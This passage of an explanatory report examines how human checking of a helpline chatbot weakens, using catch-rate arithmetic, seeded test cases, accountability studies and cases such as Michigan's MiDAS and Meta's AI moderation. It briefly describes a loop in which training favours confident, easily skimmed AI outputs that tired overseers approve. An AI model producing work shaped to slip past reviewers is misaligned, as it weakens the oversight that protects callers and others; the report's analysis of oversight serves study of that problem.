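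Simulated practice could fill some of this gap, because a trainer can present a rare case as often as they want. A responder could meet ten hidden dangers in an afternoon instead of waiting decades for them. But the experiment with novice counsellors suggests that the exercise must also tell responders afterwards about any danger they missed. If it ends when a simulated tenant thanks the responder for a prompt booking, and the responder never learns that the family was in danger, it will teach the wrong lesson.

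Simulated practice works best for dangers that somebody thought to include. Judgement in an unfamiliar case may depend on broad experience, including years of ordinary contacts in which nothing was wrong. If so, a chatbot that handles those contacts could leave responders with excellent scores but less ability to notice when something is unusual. This is an inference from Bainbridge's argument. Testing it would require unaided exercises that start before the chatbot is introduced, because a helpline can't measure its responders' earlier skill once they have lost it.

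## What changes in human effort do to the whole safety net

Disengagement, deference and lost skill all lower the catch rate, but a lower catch rate doesn't always make the public less safe. If the chatbot has improved enough, fewer callers will come to harm even though responders catch a smaller share of its failures.

### The break-even catch rate

A simple measure of the public's protection is the number of failures that get past both the chatbot and the people behind it:

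failures that reach the public = contacts × failure rate × (1 − catch rate).

Suppose the chatbot fails in 2% of the helpline's 100,000 contacts and human responders catch 80% of those failures. Of the 2,000 failures, 400 reach the public. A new version halves the failure rate to 1%, but the responders put in less effort and their catch rate falls to 50%. Now 500 of the 1,000 failures reach the public, 25% more than before.

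To let through no more than 400 of the new chatbot's 1,000 failures, people have to catch at least 60% of them. In general,

break-even catch rate = 1 − (old failure rate ÷ new failure rate) × (1 − old catch rate).

If the chatbot's failure rate had fallen only to 1.5%, the break-even rate would be 73%. At 0.5% it would be 20%, and at 0.4% it would be zero, because the chatbot alone would then fail only 400 people. The more the chatbot improves, the more people can relax before the safety net as a whole gets worse.

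A sudden collapse in checking could therefore do the most damage after the AI has improved modestly. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked AI-written financial briefs, some of which contained one wrong figure. In 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or nine items, and it switched between the two at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. The experiment did not test people, but suppose human responders caught 80% of failures at a 5% failure rate and stopped checking altogether at 2%. Over 100,000 tasks, the number of failures that got through would double from 1,000 to 2,000.

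The total number of failures also depends on the number of contacts. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. At the helpline, if the new chatbot attracted twice as many contacts, the break-even catch rate would be 80% again. But the extra callers might otherwise have had no help, so the helpline should look at failures per contact as well as the total.

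### When some failures are worse than others

The formula counts a wrong appointment and a gas leak equally. Suppose 1,980 of the old chatbot's failures are minor and cost the caller $50 each, while 20 are dangerous and cost $10,000 each. The new chatbot halves the minor failures to 990 but still has all 20 dangerous ones. The total cost depends on where responders put their effort.

| | Minor failures that get through | Dangerous failures that get through | Total harm |
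|---|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot, people catch 80% of both | 396 | 4 | $59,800 |
| New chatbot, people catch 80% of minor and 50% of dangerous | 198 | 10 | $109,900 |
| New chatbot, people catch 40% of minor and 90% of dangerous | 594 | 2 | $49,700 |

In the second row, the number of failures that get through roughly halves, but the harm rises by 84%. This could happen if the AI scorer checks addresses and appointment times but not symptoms. In the third row, more failures get through than with the old chatbot, but they do less harm. A fall in the overall catch rate is therefore not by itself a good reason to worry if responders have stopped checking things that hardly matter.

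### Misses that people and AI share

A manager who tests responders on ordinary cases will probably overestimate how often they catch the chatbot's mistakes, because cases that confuse the chatbot may also confuse people. The relevant figure is how often people are right when the chatbot is wrong.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people answered 62.5% of all the questions correctly, but only 36.7% of those that one of Anthropic's Sonnet models got wrong. In another condition, where people first saw candidate answers from the model, overall accuracy was almost the same, at 61.7%, but accuracy on the model's mistakes was only 20.6%. Tracking only overall accuracy would have missed this 44% relative drop in useful corrections.

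The comparison between conditions was observational, so the suggestions may not have caused the whole drop. The researchers also deliberately chose tasks that AI finds difficult. They found that an AI's errors correlated less with people's errors (0.41) than with a second AI's (0.60), so a human backstop may catch failures that a second AI would miss.

A better chatbot may not protect more callers, even if responders try as hard as ever, because the failures that remain may be the ones people also tend to miss. Suppose the old chatbot fails 2,000 times. Half of these failures are obvious, and people catch them all. The other half are subtle, and people catch 60%. The overall catch rate is 80%, and 400 failures get through. If the new version eliminates only the obvious failures, the catch rate falls to 60% and 400 still get through, because people were already catching the failures it eliminated.

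Some of the overlap between human and AI errors may come from training. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. The models could therefore have learned some of the reviewers' mistakes. In other cases, the task is hard for both humans and AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that breast lesions that are hard for radiologists are also hard for AI, and proposes that hospitals compare both sets of errors on the same cases.

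At the helpline, the worst overlap arises because the chatbot can close contacts. If failures are spread evenly, 600 of the 2,000 are in the 30% of contacts that the chatbot closes. Suppose responders review every escalated case and a random tenth of the closed contacts, and catch 90% of the failures in what they review. They then catch only 66% of all failures, and 540 of the 686 that get through are in closed contacts nobody reviewed.

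*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated US food-assistance programmes in which an AI flagged 80% of detectable errors and people corrected 80% of the real errors it flagged. When either rate fell to 60%, just 17 jurisdictions reached the target if people reviewed only flagged cases. When people also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 25 jurisdictions reached it after the drop in AI detection and 24 after the drop in human correction. In the simulation, a drop in human correction did about as much harm as an equal drop in AI detection, and reviewing unflagged cases helped with both.

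### When cases wait in a queue

Catching a failure helps only if someone reaches the case in time. Suppose 11 responders receive 40 escalated contacts an hour at random times, and each contact takes 13 minutes on average. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about two minutes. If responders read every transcript first, bringing the average contact to 15 minutes, the wait rises to about ten minutes because responders are busy 91% of the time instead of 79%. A twelfth responder would cut the wait to less than three and a half minutes. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) also describes delays rising sharply once staff are busy more than about 80% of the time.

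More careful checking can therefore harm the people in the queue unless the helpline adds staff. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, treats escalation as ineffective when the expected wait is longer than the time in which an action can be undone. A ten-minute wait could matter a great deal to a family breathing carbon monoxide, though it makes little difference to someone with a wrong appointment.

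An AI's accuracy alone doesn't determine how many staff it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 100,000 contacts a year, that would be a difference of 9,600 reviews.

Official waiting times can leave out the people who never get through. About 25 million calls to the US Social Security Administration's national helpline ended without service in the 2025 financial year, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025). The agency left these calls out of its average waits and cancelled any callback that staff hadn't made by the end of the day. In July 2025, about 1,000 employees from local offices began helping with calls each day.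 The average time to answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July, though the extra staff may not have been the only reason.

### Attention freed for other cases

Responders also make mistakes, and an AI that saves them time may reduce these. At Taobao, workers who supervised the AI gave slightly better service on their other chats. Suppose the helpline's responders make mistakes in 1% of the 70,000 contacts they handle, or 700 a year. In the first example, 100 more failures got through with the new chatbot. If responders used their spare attention to cut their mistakes to 600, the combined total of failures and mistakes would stay the same, although different callers would be harmed.

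*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that organisations are unlikely to get both the time savings and the safety, because verifying an AI's analysis properly means repeating the work, so the AI saves time only if people relax their checks. This is convincing for a long analysis, but less so at the helpline, where reading a transcript takes two minutes and a conversation takes much longer. Even there, a manager can't count the two minutes spent checking as time saved.

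### Less human review in Michigan and Sweden

Michigan's unemployment agency removed human review from many fraud decisions. Its automated system, MiDAS, ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and falsely accused about 20,000 people, Government Technology reported. A state review found that 93% of the automated findings it examined were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

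The number of false accusations almost certainly rose. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times its yearly average. At its usual rate, the agency would have recorded fewer than 10,000 cases in those 22 months. Even if all of those had been wrong, 20,000 false accusations would be a large increase. But the system also searched claims going back to 2007, so the loss of human review doesn't explain the whole rise.

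Staff involvement did not guarantee good decisions either. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). That is about half the error rate of the automated decisions, but the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wage information. Staff who worked from the same averages as the computer would have struggled to notice the problem.

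A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening had the opposite result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. This cut radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

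The safety net failed when screening missed a cancer that doctors then diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. There were 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result ruled out a 20% increase, the limit the researchers had set. Screening with AI also found a larger share of the cancers (80.5% against 73.8%) and did not cause more false alarms.

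The radiologists did less reading in total, but someone still read every scan. The trial doesn't show how hard they tried on each scan, and it didn't test AI scoring of their work. The researchers counted cancers that appeared after screening, so a cancer missed at screening could still enter the results. Most helplines have no comparable way to learn what happened to a caller after a routine booking.

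### How a weaker safety net can look stronger

Without independent follow-up, a manager knows only how many failures people have recorded. If people check less, they record fewer failures, and the chatbot appears to improve. In this table, its actual failure rate stays at 2% of 100,000 contacts.

| Catch rate | Failures recorded | Apparent failure rate | Failures that reach the public |
|---|---|---|---|
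| 80% | 1,600 | 1.6% | 400 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 25% | 500 | 0.5% | 1,500 |

A manager who trusts the apparent failure rate may cut staff or ask for fewer checks, which lowers the catch rate again. Eventually complaints become the main remaining sign of failures, but people are much less likely to complain about a danger they never noticed. The manager can't detect the problem from recorded failures alone, because a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% and a 50% catch rate would also produce 500 recorded failures. In that case, only 500 failures would reach the public instead of 1,500.

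Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a related loop that doesn't involve staffing cuts. Tired or inattentive overseers approve an AI's work too easily, and developers treat the approvals as evidence of success. Training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful oversight even harder. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop and don't measure it.

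Nobody has documented the whole staffing loop either, but there is evidence for some of its steps. Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) reported that officials said MiDAS was saving money and rooting out fraud, while critics said it was accusing innocent people. The error rate became clear only after people reviewed the cases. The victims knew that the state had accused them, so they and their lawyers could raise the alarm, but the tenant with the boiler would have no such warning.

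A measure of success can leave out automated work, as the Social Security helpline shows. Automated services handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in the 2025 financial year, up from about 300,000 the year before. In the post-call survey, 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact, but callers who dealt only with automation couldn't take part. KFF Health News describes a caller who got canned answers to a specific question until the chatbot glitched and passed him to an agent. Had he given up before then, he couldn't have reported the problem in the survey. The agency can still find some of these failures, because it reviews transcripts of automated calls and collects feedback on its website.

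There is less evidence that apparent improvement leads to staff cuts. The Social Security helpline's phone staff fell by 13% between October 2024 and June 2025, but the whole agency was being reorganised at the time. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests by June 2026. The company says its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers, and it promised in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) to put AI first only where it consistently beats existing systems in tests. If those tests are sound, Meta is relying on a direct comparison rather than a fall in recorded errors.

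Whether Meta's users are worse off is disputed. In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Dupré (2026) reports that employees described "skeleton teams" with as little as half their former staff and said wrongful removals had become harder to fix. But Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says the prevalence of harmful content stayed about the same in most categories. It also puts enforcement precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which implies that about one action in twelve was wrong. These figures don't show what would have happened with more human reviewers.

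Complaints have become important there. Wallace describes wrongful restrictions that became known after a US political movement protested and the Brazilian president's campaign went to court. Ordinary users have less influence, and their appeals often go to more AI, according to Constantin's *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026). Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. Meta has also begun using AI to measure how much harmful content remains, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), so the measurement could share some of the moderation system's errors.

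Organisations can reverse such cuts. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Ford replaced veteran engineers with automated quality checks, then put 350 experienced engineers back on quality in 2026. Ford had a strong reason to notice the problem because a carmaker pays for missed defects through repairs and recalls, whereas most of the harm falls on the caller when a helpline misses a danger.

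## Which ways of scoring and staffing keep people checking

A helpline seldom finds out about the dangers its responders miss, so it needs another way to learn whether they are still checking, such as planting test cases among the real ones.

### Fake threats in real luggage

Airports have long used seeded test cases. Their security screeners search X-ray images of luggage for guns and bombs but almost never see a real one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts pre-recorded pictures of weapons into some of the X-rays. Schwaninger and Wales note in *One year later* that the principle is older than airport screening, and they quote a 1964 text about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

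People tend to miss things that hardly ever appear, and showing baggage screeners fake threats counters this. The software that inserts the fake threats also tells screeners at once whether they caught or missed one, feedback they rarely get with real luggage. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they resume work if their catch rate falls below a minimum.

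Screeners at the European airport in that study caught 88% of the fake threats, but neither the 2022 study nor its follow-up measured how much these tests improve the detection of real weapons. To measure that, an airport would have to show fake threats to only one of two similar groups of screeners, then send dummy weapons past both groups and see which caught more.

People may also learn to recognise the tests. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the test images, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of the images where the software had added a weapon to loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those where it had added one to a bag.

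In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) measured how much such flaws help screeners. They had 83 other screeners search the same images. Threats were easier to find when they lined up badly with the objects around them, but not when they seemed to pass through other objects. The researchers estimate that without the badly aligned threats, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of the fake threats instead of 11.7%.

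The flaws therefore improved the screeners' scores by only about one percentage point. But that figure doesn't measure whether people who look for odd images get worse at finding real bombs, which would matter more. A helpline would run the same risk if it tested its staff with an invented tenant at a non-existent address. Reusing the chatbot's old mistakes as tests would reduce that risk.

Test results are also an unreliable measure of one person's performance over a short period. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling a large number of results. If 5% of the helpline's escalated cases were tests, each of its 11 responders would get about 28 tests a month. Someone who really catches 80% of failures would usually score between 65% and 95% in a month, so a monthly ranking would mostly reflect luck. Over a year, the same person would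 usually score between 76% and 84%.

Placing the tests among closed contacts avoids delaying real callers, but responders may check those contacts carefully and still skim live transcripts when the queue is long. The helpline would need at least a few tests among live cases to find out whether this happens.

### Having to answer for one's checking

Managers can also make people accountable, so that those people expect to have to justify their decisions to someone. Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, cite Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) for the idea that this pressure makes people more self-critical and more determined to find errors.

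Earlier experiments on accountability gave mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with help from an automated aid. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but not when the researchers held them accountable. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found no significant effect from imposing accountability on airline pilots. Later analyses suggested that the pilots' existing sense of accountability mattered instead. Crisis counsellors and dispatchers may resemble the pilots more than the students.

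Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 participants, who imagined doing service jobs with an AI. In the first, people reviewed four AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop. Two of the posts contained errors, such as a claim that the shop never closed. The researchers told one group to check thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, and the other to make only a basic check that no manager would review. People who felt less accountable described themselves as more complacent, and more complacent people accepted more of the posts with errors.

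This is weaker evidence that accountability keeps people checking than it seems. The main analyses appear to use people's ratings of how accountable they felt, not their assigned group, so they lose much of the benefit of random assignment. The groups also received different instructions about how thoroughly to check, so people may have checked less because the researchers had asked them to. Once the analysis adjusted for complacency, accountability had no clear further link to accepting errors.

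Workload also seemed to matter. In a refund task, low accountability was most strongly linked to complacency when the procedure was detailed and participants imagined having several urgent jobs at once. But accountability can slow people down. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people worked with an AI, and those who expected to justify their strategy took longer, which would lengthen the queue at a busy helpline.

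*The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society, 2026) objects that people who supervise AI without enough authority or resources become "liability sponges", blamed for failures that others caused. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) argues that time pressure and productivity targets turn review into routine acceptance. If a responder has two minutes for a case that needs four, requiring their signature mainly helps the employer assign blame.

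### Process or results?

A helpline could hold responders accountable for their process (whether they read the transcript and asked about symptoms) or for their results. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine laboratory experiments with 1,080 participants and found no overall difference in performance between the two. Accountability for results worked better on complex tasks, and accountability for process worked better on simple ones. But only three of the experiments used simple tasks, and results varied widely even among similar tasks.

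Other research gives reason for caution. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability consistently helped with simple judgements, but that the advantage didn't extend to more complex ones. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2023), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, found that asking people to justify their process didn't change how accurate they were or which strategies they used.

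In their last experiment, Le and Kunz compared judging people on procedure with judging them on results. About 240 people handled a warranty claim in which the AI's letter blamed the customer's power supply, although a diagnostic report pointed to a possible defect in the television. When participants expected to be judged on whether they followed procedure, the more complacent ones were more willing to rely on the wrong letter. Complacency made no clear difference among those who expected to be judged on results. But on average, that group was not clearly less willing to rely on the letter than the procedure group, so the experiment doesn't show that a helpline should switch to judging people on results.

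Scoring responders on results has a particular drawback at a helpline, because complaints reveal false alarms more often than missed dangers. Seeded test cases avoid this problem because the right answer is known in advance. A helpline could sensibly check whether responders complete simple steps, such as opening the transcript, and use results on test cases to assess their judgement. This is a proposal based on the pattern in the experiments. Responders could still get round the check on simple steps by opening transcripts without reading them.

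### Adding a second person

A second reviewer adds less protection than one might expect. In an experiment Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students operated a simplified flight simulator. Half had an automated aid that announced events on the instruments but missed six of them. These students missed an average of 2.4 of the six, while students without the aid missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed about four of them, even though they knew the instruments contradicting it were always accurate.

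Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events the aid hadn't announced and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but didn't help them notice unannounced events. The tenant's boiler case is an unannounced event, so a course about trusting AI too much might not help there either.

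One likely reason is that people feel less responsible when they share a task. *Check the box!* notes that this happens with machines as well as with colleagues. Suppose one responder catches 80% of failures. If a second, equally careful responder reviews the same cases and their misses are unrelated, 4% get past both. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and their catch rates fall to 60%, 16% get through. The helpline has then doubled its checking costs, yet it misses almost as many failures as the 20% that one careful responder would miss. Hiding each reviewer's answer from the other would at least stop them from simply agreeing.

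### Changing how scores work

Using AI scores only for coaching, and not for pay or appraisals, removes a financial reason to avoid checks that lower the score. Feedback of this kind improved results in the European call centre and the debt-collection experiment, but neither study varied whether the scores affected pay or appraisals, so the case for keeping them separate rests on reasoning. This approach also relies on managers to ignore low scores they have seen. It would be safer to let only the coach see the AI's scores and to give the manager a year's pooled results on test cases.

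Adjusting scores for difficulty has more practical support, because research on airport screening recommends adjusting for each image's difficulty. Suppose responders typically catch 90% of easy test failures and 50% of hard ones. A responder given 20 easy tests and 10 hard ones should catch about 23, while one given 10 easy and 20 hard should catch about 19. If both catch 21, the first is doing slightly worse than expected and the second slightly better.

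The helpline needs to know which tests are hard, and it can't learn this from the chatbot's labels. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimated difficulty from how often screeners had missed each fake threat, with an average of 376 results per threat. A small helpline would struggle to do the same. If it rotated 100 test cases, each would appear about 37 times a year, but every responder would see it three times and probably recognise it. With 1,000 test cases, responders would rarely recognise one, but each would produce only four results a year, far too few to estimate its difficulty. Several helplines could solve this by sharing a library of tests.

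In the UK call centres, workers felt less negative about AI scoring where a manager could correct the scores, but that doesn't show that they checked more. Appeals also correct only the scores that are too low, because a responder has no reason to challenge the 96% they got for a conversation in which they missed carbon monoxide. Managers would need to review a random sample of high scores as well.

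A scorer that makes different mistakes from the chatbot should penalise fewer correct overrides, but a scorer bought from another company may still make the same mistakes. The helpline can use seeded test cases to check whether the scorer marks correct overrides as faults. If it often does, managers should stop using it to judge overrides.

### Making the work worth doing

Good scoring may not be enough to keep people checking if the work is dull. Sterz and colleagues argue that effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own attention, and the motivation to do the job properly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) used this framework to ask what kind of software would keep people motivated.

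Their workshops involved 12 people with experience of grading students' work. Participants had 20 minutes to supervise an AI that had graded 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading everything, which they found inefficient and frustrating. They then proposed focusing on answers with no marks or full marks, or on students who had narrowly failed. Some preferred to check whatever was easiest or most fun.

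Participants also sketched their ideal software. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer, because it encouraged people to grade everything again. The designs included filters, the AI's confidence scores and, in one group, a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers with colleagues. The researchers turned these ideas into twelve design considerations but didn't test whether any of them helped people catch mistakes.

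A later three-month study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), examined real oversight work by eight tutors on a university statistics course, where 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors found this repetitive and didn't know whether their comments changed anything.

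In week nine, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, send messages to students and receive feedback on their own comments. The researchers also changed the assistant's instructions once to reflect what the tutors had said.

The tutors liked the filter and the sense of community from sharing conversations. Nearly all reported a greater sense of mastery but still doubted that their work had much effect, and all but one rated the task as sociable as before or less so. They used the new software for only about three weeks, there was no comparison group, and nobody measured how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught.

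Letting responders choose which closed contacts they review, the most popular change, could make a helpline less safe. Tutors who had a choice picked the conversations they found most stimulating, and responders who did the same would probably skip a polite message about a boiler appointment. A helpline could let responders choose some of the contacts and assign the rest at random.

The tutors' main complaint suggests a cheaper improvement. If responders never hear what happened after they corrected the chatbot, they have little reason to think checking matters. Telling them that an engineer did find a gas leak would make a catch more rewarding without any bonus. It is unknown whether this would raise catch rates.

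The tutors also contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. A helpline that scores responders on catching failures would have the same problem. Someone has to decide, for example, how likely carbon monoxide must be before a responder sends a family outside, and better software can't make that decision for them.

### What the law requires

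The EU's AI Act classifies software that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using it, and must assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it. According to Pannini and Benassi, the oversight requirement applies from December 2027. These duties mainly protect the workers the AI scores. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned most workplace software that infers emotions from biometric data such as a person's voice. The ban could rule out some sentiment scores, but probably not those that use only the words in a transcript.

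Other parts of the Act protect the public. Software that classifies emergency calls is high-risk, as is software that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. A chatbot that only answers questions and books repairs probably isn't. If it isn't, the law would require closer supervision of the AI that scores a responder than of the chatbot the responder backs up.

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and workers can request a review and get a written reply within two weeks. The directive also protects staff who oversee a platform's automated systems from being dismissed or disciplined for overriding them. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive protects scored workers but not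 a helpline's ordinary employees, and the public benefits only indirectly.

Pannini and Benassi write that the UK has no AI-specific legislation and relies on regulators in each sector to apply general principles. UK data protection law lets workers and members of the public contest significant decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. But that safeguard may not apply if a manager gives real thought to a score before disciplining someone, even if the score was wrong.

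None of these laws sets a minimum catch rate for human overseers. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) proposes that rules require reviewers to show that they can override an AI, not just be present, and that staff regularly practise working without the AI. A regulator could ask a helpline to prove that its staff can override the AI by using seeded test cases. The regulator would have to supply or inspect the cases, because a helpline that must report a high catch rate has a reason to plant easy ones.
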